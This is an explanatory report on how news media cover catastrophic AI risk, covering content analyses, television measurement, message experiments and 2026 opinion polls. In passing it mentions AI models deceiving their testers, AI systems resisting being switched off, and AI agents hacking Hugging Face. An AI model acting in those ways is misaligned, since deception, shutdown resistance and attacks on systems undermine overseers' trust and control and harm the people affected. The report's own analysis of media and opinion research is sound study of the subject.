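In a content analysis, researchers classify a large sample of news items by fixed rules and count the results. This can show what share of AI news concerns catastrophe and whether outlets on the left or the right mention it more, which individual examples such as Hinton's interviews or the quarrel over handover cannot. The best available estimate is that about 3 percent of news articles that mention AI raise the possibility of extinction or something close to it. Among articles that report some harm from AI, the share is about 7 percent.

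Those figures cover January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes Hinton's departure from Google and the 22-word statement on extinction, but not the attack on Hugging Face or Jacob Coxon's resignation. None of the main content analyses reaches September 2026, and most end much earlier.

### Extinction among the other harms

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for English-language articles from 27 countries. They used 41 search terms, including "chatbot", "deepfake" and "driverless car". They could not retrieve about three quarters of the articles because of paywalls and missing pages, which left 42,853. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list every AI harm each article reported and sort the harms into categories. GPT-4o found at least one harm in 16,312 articles.

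Societal risks, chiefly lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of those 16,312 articles, and legal or rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Cognitive risks, such as relying on AI too much, appeared in 14.2 percent, and harmful content in 8.3 percent. Existential risks ranked fifth at 7.2 percent, ahead of only environmental risks at 1.9 percent.

Existential risk was more prominent than its rank of fifth out of six suggests. The researchers started with 12 categories and dropped six because GPT-4o classified them badly. Two of the researchers had also sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand into 30 narrower categories. Existential risk ranked eighth among those, with 38 harms, just ahead of discrimination with 37 and well ahead of environmental damage with 18.

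The 7.2 percent figure is probably a little too high. On the hand-sorted sample, GPT-4o put about 48 harms in the existential category, while people had put 38 there. The instructions printed in the paper give GPT-4o the wrong definition of existential threats, apparently pasted from the category on unequal access to AI. It still found 95 percent of the harms that people had labelled existential, so it presumably relied on the category's name.

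Among articles that reported a harm, existential risk came up most often in those from Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent, and least often in those from Africa. The figure for North America was 6.7 percent. The sample is a weak basis for comparing continents because it includes only English-language articles and none from Latin America. More than 90 percent of the Middle Eastern articles came from Israel, and 43 percent of the whole sample came from the United States.

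The numbers are also relevant to Natasha Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Nearly four times as many articles mentioned existential risk as mentioned environmental damage, one of the harms she had in mind when she wrote about data centres. But 25.3 percent of the articles mentioned economic harm, more than three times as many as mentioned existential risk. Even if talk of extinction was crowding out other worries before 2025, it had not crowded out worries about jobs.

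### Left and right

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of their articles against 6.8 percent. Allaham and colleagues took the political labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Outlets the site rates as least biased reported less on nearly every kind of risk. The much higher figure for existential risk in right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, 23.1 percent, is based on very few articles. The percentages reported for that group are consistent with three out of 13.

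A second study by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined American outlets more closely. It used the same database and months but covered only six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time the researchers sorted harms into seven categories devised at MIT. Of the 12,385 articles that reported a harm, 7,983 came from American outlets.

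Misuse of AI appeared in 43.1 percent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 36.2 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36.1 percent of articles compared with 24.9 percent. They less often covered the category that combines jobs, inequality and the environment, which appeared in 25.7 percent of their articles and 36.7 percent of those from left-leaning outlets.

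As this suggests, American conservatives worry more than liberals about discrimination by AI, but about a different kind. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and an image generator that showed the founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error and about lenders' software that turned down applicants of color. The researchers put all of this in one category. Their misuse category was just as mixed. It included fears on the right that the government would "make AI woke" and fears on the left that AI would help far-right conspiracy theorists.

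The study has no separate category for extinction, but it has one for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. In that category, Allaham and colleagues also noticed that left-leaning outlets tended to write about systems that perform poorly, such as a chatbot with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on systems so capable that they might cause mass harm or extinction. The researchers give examples but no count, though the pattern is consistent with the gap between 9.1 and 6.8 percent in their larger study.

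That gap is easy to overstate, because only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets, and more than half of those came from two websites, Hot Air and NewsBusters. NewsBusters exists to criticise what other outlets report, and its writer Jorge Bonilla complained about "doomerism" on the evening news. An article that quotes a network's warning about extinction in order to mock it could easily count as one that reports the risk. The counts therefore suggest that the American right was at least as aware of the subject as the left, but they cannot show which side believed the warning.

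Coverage also differed by country. The category for jobs, inequality and the environment appeared in 44.7 percent of South African articles and 25.2 percent of Israeli ones. The category for safety, failures and limitations ranged from 14.4 percent of articles in Australia to 21.4 percent in Israel, with Britain at 18.9 percent and the United States at 20.1 percent. The South African and Israeli samples each have fewer than 300 articles from three or four websites, so one editor's interests could noticeably change the percentages for those countries.

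### Before and after ChatGPT

In the year before ChatGPT's launch, the leading American newspapers were more inclined to complain that AI did not work. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles with AI as a central topic, published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles for 40 features, including whether benefits or drawbacks dominated and whether the language was grandiose or disappointed.

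Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent, but the papers differed widely. At the *Journal*, benefits dominated in 58 percent of articles and costs in 27 percent. At the *Post*, benefits dominated in 29 percent and costs in 50 percent. The *Times* fell in between. The most common cost, mentioned in 53 percent of all articles, was that AI had shortcomings. Disappointed language was more common than grandiose language, but most articles contained neither.

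Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned mass job losses. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it were usually criticising it. The *Post* published the most extreme statements in both directions, including one columnist's worry that people might have "spawned something we cannot govern", but such statements were rare even there.

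*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. The researchers collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. For each sentence about AI, software labelled the situations that its words evoke. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a warning, which has a speaker and a topic. The researchers then picked out the situations connected with danger, such as crime, weapons and deception.

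The share of articles with at least one such label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Part of this increase came from length, because articles after the launch contained roughly 15 percent more sentences about AI, which gave a word like "warn" more chances to appear. By a rough calculation, the extra sentences would have raised the share to about 42 percent even if danger had stayed equally common in each sentence. The study also measured danger's share of all labels, which extra sentences alone would not raise. That share rose from 1.76 percent before the launch to 2.19 percent afterwards, an increase of about a quarter.

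Danger is a much wider category than catastrophe. One of the paper's examples of a warning is the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" Two people read 400 of the sentences, half from each period, to identify the dangers. AI was the source of danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also doubled, from roughly 15 to 30 percent, and warnings about extinction would presumably fall in that group.

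Ryazanov and colleagues are right not to claim they have shown that ChatGPT caused the change. The second six months also include the open letter calling for a pause and Hinton's departure from Google. Their sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the statement on extinction.

The change in percentages also understates the increase readers would have noticed. The sample averages 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it. At the shares above, articles with some language of danger rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. The researchers found the articles through Google, which they note may favour recent ones, so the true increase may be smaller, though it was surely still large.

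João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined a longer period, from June 2020 to September 2023, in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as inevitable and its consequences as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of the big technology companies and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI. He has a point about extinction risk, because a ban on superintelligence makes sense only if people can decide not to build it.

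### Mostly positive, and led by industry

Other research has found more positive coverage. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which Nielsen wrote when he directed the Reuters Institute at Oxford, cites a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues. Most of the studies found that coverage of AI had grown strongly, was favourable to AI and treated it as an economic story. Nielsen has heard computer scientists complain in private about relentlessly negative stories and "killer robots", and he thinks the research mostly contradicts them.

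He attributes the favourable tone largely to journalists' sources. In a 2018 study of the British press, nearly 60 percent of articles about AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Vicsek and colleagues also found that tone varied with sources. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 percent of articles that quoted no such people.

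Most of this research predates the surge in coverage that followed ChatGPT. In 2018 industry sources were promoting products. By 2023 some of them were also warning about extinction, and by September 2026 the head of Anthropic was calling for a slowdown. Journalists who rely on industry for their stories will report these fears as readily as product launches. Their reliance on industry once made the coverage cheerful and may since have helped make it alarming, but nobody has yet counted the sources in recent coverage to check.

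### The same articles under two rules

These findings can all be true, because the researchers asked different questions. Coverage can be favourable overall, put more emphasis on danger than it used to, and still mention extinction in only one article out of 35.

The researchers also read different sources. Vicsek and colleagues chose three prestigious newspapers that charge for access, while Ryazanov and colleagues excluded such papers because most people read free sites. Magalhães and Smit looked for themes, and a comparison with nuclear weapons can be a theme in all three of their newspapers without appearing in many articles.

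How a study defines its risk categories may affect its counts most. In the 27-country study, existential risks appeared in 6.7 percent of North American articles that reported a harm. In the six-country study, MIT's safety category, which includes extinction, appeared in 20.1 percent of American articles that reported a harm. The same people did both studies, using the same database and the same months, but the 27-country study's category covers the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, while MIT's also includes systems that are unreliable or that nobody can explain.

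Suppose a researcher has 100 articles that each report some harm from AI. The articles in this table are invented, but the totals are close to the published results.

| What the article reports | Articles | Counted as existential risk | Counted as safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist warns that AI could wipe out humanity | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| An AI model deceives the people testing it | 4 | 0 | 4 |
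| A driverless car fails in heavy rain | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| AI threatens jobs or privacy | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 7 | 20 |

A critic of the media could use the last column to say that a fifth of the coverage concerns dangerous AI, while someone who thinks the press ignores extinction could use the column before it and say 7 percent. Both figures are consistent with a correct reading of the articles. The four articles about deception, which a count of the word "extinction" would leave out, are the hardest to place because deception by an AI system is evidence for the second and third steps of the argument about loss of control.

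The share also depends on whether a researcher divides by the articles that report harm, all articles, or all the harms reported. The 27-country sample has about 163 articles that report no harm for every 100 that do. With 163 such articles added to the table, the seven warnings make up 2.7 percent of the total. If each of the original 100 articles reports about three harms, the average in that study, the warnings make up little more than 2 percent of all the harms.

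The share of articles that mention extinction depends heavily on the search terms. Allaham and colleagues included "virtual reality", "machine translation" and "weapons system" among their 41 terms. Many articles that contain one of these would have no reason to mention extinction, so including them lowers the share. A study of the same coverage, limited to articles about advanced AI, would find a larger share.

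### Measuring television

Television coverage is harder to count than print coverage, and researchers have counted much less of it. They mostly work from closed captions, the text that broadcasters transmit for deaf viewers. The Internet Archive, a digital library, keeps recordings and captions of American news programmes. The GDELT Project, which also runs the database of online news, has a tool that searches those captions for any word and shows how often it came up on each channel. The tool includes the cable channels and, from July 2010, the evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC.

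GDELT has also begun to measure the text on the screen. Software reads the text in one image for every second of video, including headlines and the crawl at the bottom, and adds up the seconds in which a word is visible. GDELT's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* gives preliminary totals for CNN, Fox News and MSNBC (now MS NOW) from January 2025 to early June 2026. Words for Iran were on screen for about 1,980 hours, words for immigration for 467 and words for inflation for 81. The word "ballroom", a reference to President Trump's plan to build one at the White House, was on screen for 47.

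Television coverage can be measured by spoken words or by text on the screen. The GDELT Project's *Tracing Nixon On Television News Over 17 Years* charts both, counting how often people said the former president's name and how many seconds it was visible. The two can differ because a headline can stay up through a ten-minute conversation in which nobody repeats it, or a word can run along the crawl while the anchor talks about something else. Neither measure shows how long anyone discussed the subject.

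Stanford HAI's *Scrutinizing Cable News* (2020) describes a third tool, the Stanford Cable TV News Analyzer, which matches transcripts to video and uses face recognition to work out how long a public figure was on screen. At its launch it held more than 270,000 hours of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, going back to January 2010. Someone could use such a tool to compare Geoffrey Hinton's time on cable news with Yann LeCun's, which would be a good test of whether the channels gave sceptics a fair hearing.

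Few people have used these archives to study AI. In *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers at Columbia University used GDELT's data to track coverage of the chatbot over its first six months. Near-daily television coverage began in early 2023. The business channel CNBC covered ChatGPT the most, and among the three big cable news channels, CNN and Fox News covered it more than MSNBC. Fox's coverage often mentioned Elon Musk, and one of its hosts called the chatbot a "woke superweapon". This matches what Allaham and colleagues found on right-leaning websites.

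A year later, in April 2024, the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* reported that the company had largely disappeared from television even though it still led the industry. Mentions of one company are a poor measure of coverage of the whole subject, but the note is a reminder that television coverage of a technology can fall while the technology keeps improving.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for "superintelligence" or for "extinction" in connection with AI. Such a count would be hard to make because "extinction" also appears in stories about wildlife, and many people describe superintelligence without using the word. In a 2023 interview with Geoff Bennett, for example, Hinton used the example of getting to the airport to explain why a machine might seek control. It was the best explanation of the risk he gave in a television interview that year,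 and a search for either word would probably miss it.

### The example of climate change

Regular counting makes it possible to track coverage over time, as it has for climate change. Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025* reports that ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast eight hours and 25 minutes of climate coverage that year, in 201 segments. This was 35 percent less than in 2024, and far below the record of 23 hours in 2022. The segments averaged two and a half minutes, and the three networks combined averaged less than a minute and a half a day.

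Media Matters is a liberal group that wants more coverage of climate change, much as NewsBusters wants less alarm about AI. But it publishes its counting rules, so readers who distrust its totals can check them. Its *How national TV news networks covered Earth Day in 2026* searched transcripts for words such as "climate" and "carbon" and timed the coverage it found. It counted a segment only if the environment was the stated topic or at least two speakers discussed it with each other. It classed a remark that nobody took up as a mention, and an anchor's promotion of a later item as a teaser. By these rules, the three networks devoted 33 minutes to Earth Day in 2026, down from 71 in 2022.

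The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado also counts climate coverage, tracking 131 newspapers, radio stations and television outlets in 59 countries. According to CU Boulder (2026), coverage fell by 14 percent in 2025, compared with the 35 percent drop on American network television. Both counts continue from year to year, so they show whether interest is rising or falling.

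Media Matters' rules would work for AI with almost no change. Bennett's seven minutes with Amrith Ramkumar would count as a segment, and an anchor's passing joke about killer robots would count as a mention. A researcher could start with the evening newscasts, which GDELT makes searchable, and time every segment on catastrophic AI risk from the summer of 2026 to the end of the year. That would show whether the night all three networks led with AI began a period of steady coverage or was part of one busy week.

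## What readers and viewers take from the coverage

Measuring the amount of coverage can't show whether it changed anyone's mind, so researchers have shown people news about AI and questioned them straight afterwards. The experiments suggest that a single article or clip makes people rate the danger of extinction somewhat higher, and that such warnings do not reliably make readers care less about AI's present harms. Polls use more representative samples but are much weaker evidence of the media's influence. In one poll from September 2026, 73 percent of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but opinions about AI's pace and its effect on daily life were about the same as in the spring.

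### Real news items, shown to groups of 50

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, ran its first experiment in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and divided them into ten groups of 50. Each group answered the same questions before and after reading or watching one real news item about AI and extinction.

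Participants twice listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The Observatory counted someone's awareness as raised if AI appeared only on the second list or ranked higher there than on the first. Awareness rose for 40 percent of participants on average, ranging from 26 to 64 percent depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

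In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the experiment with seven new groups of 50 Americans and added a question about their level of concern, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the results, several of which are approximate. Two of the seven items came from *Time*, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the other by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy.

| News item | Participants whose awareness rose | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) | Participants with some trust in the outlet |
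|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| *Time*, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | 4 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| Fox News, article | About 30% | 4 points | 0.9 | 55% |
| Fox News, video | About 30% | 8 points | 0.7 | 62% |

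In groups of 50, *The Economist*'s 52 percent was two people more than its nearest rivals' 48 percent. Its lead over each Fox item was about 11 people, which is probably too large to be chance. Viewers of the Fox video raised their average estimate of extinction risk as much as *The Economist*'s readers did, but their concern rose the least of any group. Their median estimate hardly moved, so a few very large increases may explain the rise in the average.

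The Observatory also found that, across both rounds, longer articles tended to raise awareness more than shorter ones, and longer videos did slightly better than shorter videos. Awareness also tended to rise more when participants trusted the outlet. There were exceptions, such as a *Washington Post* article that did much worse than a *Salon* article of similar length. The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets can raise awareness effectively, but it asked for more data on trust and length.

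### What the Observatory could not show

The experiment had no control group of people who answered the questions twice without seeing anything about AI in between. Some people in such a group would have changed their lists anyway. The Observatory counted people who moved AI up their lists and did not subtract those who moved it down, so even random changes would have looked like greater awareness. The average estimates avoid this problem because falls offset rises.

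If people answer the same questions differently after watching a clip about AI and extinction, that doesn't necessarily mean the clip changed their views. They may mention AI only because they have just heard about it. They could also guess what the study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want.

Nobody questioned the participants again a week or a month later. The Observatory noted that about half of such effects lasted in earlier research, but that research was about different messages.

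The evidence for the links with trust and length is weaker still, because the items differed in many ways at once. *The Economist* and Fox have different audiences, but they also published different arguments by different people. The two *Time* articles allow a partial check on the role of trust. Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points and the other raised it by 4, a difference that trust in the magazine cannot explain. Readers of the first study had the same difficulty explaining why a CNN clip had done so well. One credited Stephen Hawking's appearance in it, and another credited the smooth delivery of the author James Barrat.

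The choice of participants may also have put the Fox article at a disadvantage. A reader of the first study warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Such people are less likely to trust Fox. Among conservatives, the Fox article might have done better than the one in *The Economist*.

The Observatory also made an arithmetic mistake. Before seeing any news item, 6.9 percent of participants in the first round and 12.3 percent in the second listed AI as a possible cause of extinction. The Observatory called this "a growth of 178 percent," but 12.3 is 178 percent of 6.9, so the increase was 78 percent, or 5.4 percentage points. It suggested that news about ChatGPT might explain the increase, which is plausible, though the two rounds also questioned different people.

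Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. AI was named by 9 percent, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. Britain is a different country, so this doesn't prove that awareness had fallen since 2023, but it gives no sign of a continuing rise. When YouGov offered Britons a list of possible causes of extinction in 2023, about 17 percent picked AI. Some people evidently find extinction by AI plausible only once someone else has mentioned it, or are embarrassed to bring it up themselves.

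The Observatory's experiments are best read as evidence about early 2023, when many participants were probably hearing the argument for the first time. After September 2026, most Americans would already know that some researchers fear extinction, so another article would presumably change their answers less.

### Later work on messages

Later research has not settled whether length matters. In a pilot study by Noah C. Wilson, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence based on an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't easily tell an honest candidate from one who is only acting honest. Afterwards, 52 percent of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent had become more supportive of federal regulation.

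People are poor judges of how much an article has changed them, so these percentages are probably too high. Cotra's analogy, which takes three minutes to read, explains why training might fail to produce the goals developers want. PBS's seven-minute segment on Jacob Coxon left out that step.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued more broadly against leading with extinction in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They said such messages had not produced any sustained public movement, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They argued that messages about nearer harms, such as losing a job, raise concern more.

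Trippenbach and colleagues wrote this ten months before Coxon's post, which drew more attention to extinction than any earlier warning and got answers from senators within two days. The post shows that people can respond to the subject, but it is a poor counterexample to a claim about sustained mobilisation, because it got nine tenths of its views in 48 hours.

None of these studies tested whether people understood the argument better. Someone can become much more concerned after hearing that a famous scientist is frightened, without learning why. A better experiment would edit one interview into two-minute and 20-minute versions, randomly assign people to either version or to a programme about something else, and contact them again a month later. The researchers could then ask how worried people are and why an AI system might resist being switched off. If the long version left people no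 more worried but much better able to answer the second question, that would support the case for sustained interviews, and the Observatory's measures would have missed the improvement.

### Whether fear of extinction displaces other fears

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reports much stronger experiments on the narrower question of whether warnings about extinction make people worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, as Natasha Lennard and other critics fear.

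In February, May and June 2024 they recruited 10,800 people through Prolific. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the May study, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw headlines about AI's immediate harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences between outlets would not affect the results as such differences had in the Observatory's study.

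Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the final study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

Reading five extinction headlines in a row raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both the February and June studies. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose slightly in February. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

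One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In May, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. When they asked again in June with 4,800 participants, the difference was small, not significant, and in the opposite direction. The May result was most likely chance, though an effect that appears only in some circumstances is still possible.

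Their title is therefore slightly stronger than their evidence supports. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Rating scales also make distraction hard to detect, because a participant can give both dangers a nine. The experiment did not measure how legislators and editors divide their limited time, or what happens after months of coverage instead of five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention. Lennard's more serious worry was about this diversion, which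 has not been tested.

### The questions pollsters asked in 2026

Poll results on extinction depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." Its headline figure of 73 percent combines the two groups. A person who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely might still be somewhat concerned that it could potentially happen.

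The previous March, YouGov had found 41 percent concerned that a technology would cause "the end of the human race on Earth." The 32-point gap between the two polls doesn't show that fear rose by that much in six months, because they asked different questions. YouGov asked about any technology, and about whether it *would* end the human race, which is a much stronger claim than calling it a potential threat. The same people could have answered the two questions very differently on the same day.

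Headlines often went further than poll respondents' answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll, apparently the same one, under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

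Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. Misuse by humans worried 52 percent more, and autonomous agents worried 33 percent more. This is surprising after a month in which the most widely quoted warning was about losing control, and it suggests that many of the 73 percent were thinking of people misusing AI. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because someone can fear both and fear misuse more.

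People were clearer about what they wanted. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. In the poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People as different as Steve Bannon and Dario Amodei could agree with that goal, so the result is weak evidence of public support for any particular law.

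General questions about AI also drew gloomy answers, most of them before September. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reported that 57 percent of the 1,000 registered voters in an NBC News poll taken between 27 February and 3 March said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34 percent said the reverse. The Washington Times (2026) changed "risks" to "costs" when it reported this, which could make readers think of electricity bills. Smith also reported that 46 percent of the NBC voters viewed AI negatively and 26 percent positively. In a March Economist/YouGov poll, 47 percent expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative and 16 percent mostly or entirely positive (YouGov, 2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* gives a similar split for the next decade, 42 percent to 17.

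These polls agree, so Americans are very likely more negative than positive about AI. But none of the general questions mentions extinction. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver about the AP-NORC poll, and he was most worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. A poll would count both him and Coxon as negative about AI.

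### Before and after 8 September

If coverage of Coxon's resignation changed public opinion, answers to the same question should differ before and after 8 September. Few published questions allow this comparison, and most of those that nearly do are not about extinction.

The cleanest measure is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent said more harm in March, up 11 points from a year earlier. In September the figure was 53 percent, which Quinnipiac University called little changed. The 11-point increase came before most people had heard of Coxon.

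Opinions on the pace of AI were also much the same before September's news. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The poll ran from 24 to 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 percent for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May.

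These pollsters offered different answer options. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that Pew often includes this option because most people don't think about AI much. Without the unsure, the share in February who thought AI was moving too quickly rises to 75 percent, and the September figure becomes the lowest of the three. The pollsters also reached different samples, so this is no reason to think that concern about the pace fell, but it is hard to see a rise in these figures.

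Since 2023, YouGov has asked people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth." In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46 percent of more than 20,000 adults were very or somewhat concerned, and that November YouGov found 43 percent. A late 2024 survey with the same wording found 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern fell as the news about Geoffrey Hinton and the extinction statement faded.

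Worry about AI ending humanity had risen again by September 2026, but only among some people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the latest answers with those from 2023.

| Question | Earlier result | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac University, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac University) |
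| AI is developing too fast | 63% (Pew Research Center, February 2026) and 71% (YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (Labow) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (YouGov, 2023) | 61% (YouGov) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives | 45% (YouGov, 2023) | 44% (YouGov) |

The rise among liberals is the best sign in any of these polls that fear of extinction has grown. But it can't be attributed to Coxon, because the earlier figure is three years old and the increase could have come at any time since. YouGov published the comparison in mid-September, so some of the interviews may have taken place before his post.

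Unlike liberals, conservatives did not become more worried, although they had plenty of chances to hear the warning when Coxon appeared on Bret Baier's podcast and Megyn Kelly's show. This suggests that hearing it was not enough to frighten people. They may instead have followed their parties, since Trump rejected a slowdown and most of the politicians who answered Coxon with calls for regulation were Democrats. An Economist/YouGov poll taken between 18 and 21 September fits this explanation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that 53 percent of Democrats thought AI's risks were very serious, against 29 percent of Republicans. But the change among liberals could also have started earlier, for instance when they saw technology executives side with Trump.

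### Why a poll cannot show what the coverage did

Landymore wrote in a summary of the Politico poll that most Americans were "buying" the AI leaders' warning, which implies that the leaders had persuaded them. A poll taken after a burst of news can't show this, because without an earlier poll with the same question, nobody knows whether the answers changed. Pollsters tend to write questions about a subject once it is in the news, so there is often no earlier poll.

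Even when opinion has changed, the coverage may not be the cause. Between March and September 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, data centres became less popular, and many people used AI at work for the first time. In a Gallup survey taken before Coxon's post, nearly four in ten Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, Semafor reported. Causes are also hard to separate in Pew's longest series, where the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and was 52 percent again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026). News coverage of AI grew enormously between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but so did the number of people who had tried a chatbot and wondered about their jobs.

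Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not show whether coverage makes people worried, because worried people look for news about what worries them. Suppose that 40 of 100 people are already worried about AI and 60 are not. A programme about extinction attracts 30 of the worried people and 20 of the others, and changes nobody's mind. A pollster will then find that 60 percent of viewers are worried (30 of 50) but only 20 percent of non-viewers (10 of 50), so the programme will appear to have made many viewers worried.

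There is also no good figure for how many people had heard the warnings. Coxon's post had 169 million views, but that counts each time it appeared on a screen, anywhere in the world. If only a third of Americans knew about it, any effect on them would be hard to see in a national average. Pollsters could find out by first asking people what they had heard, and then how worried they were.

Pollsters who interview the same people repeatedly could run a better test. AP-NORC, YouGov and Pew draw their respondents from standing panels, so some panel members probably answered a question about AI in the summer of 2026 and could answer it again. An even better test might be possible if a survey about AI happened to be under way on the evening of 8 September. Researchers could then compare people who answered just before Coxon's post with people who answered over the next two days. Other events would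 have had little time to affect answers to Gallup's and Quinnipiac's questions.

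## What is known about awareness among journalists, editors and hosts

Pollsters have asked the public about extinction by AI many times, but surveys of reporters, editors or hosts on catastrophic AI risk are hard to find, if any exist. The available evidence comes from surveys on other subjects, what journalists publish and broadcast, and their remarks about colleagues.

### Hearing the warning, explaining it and believing it

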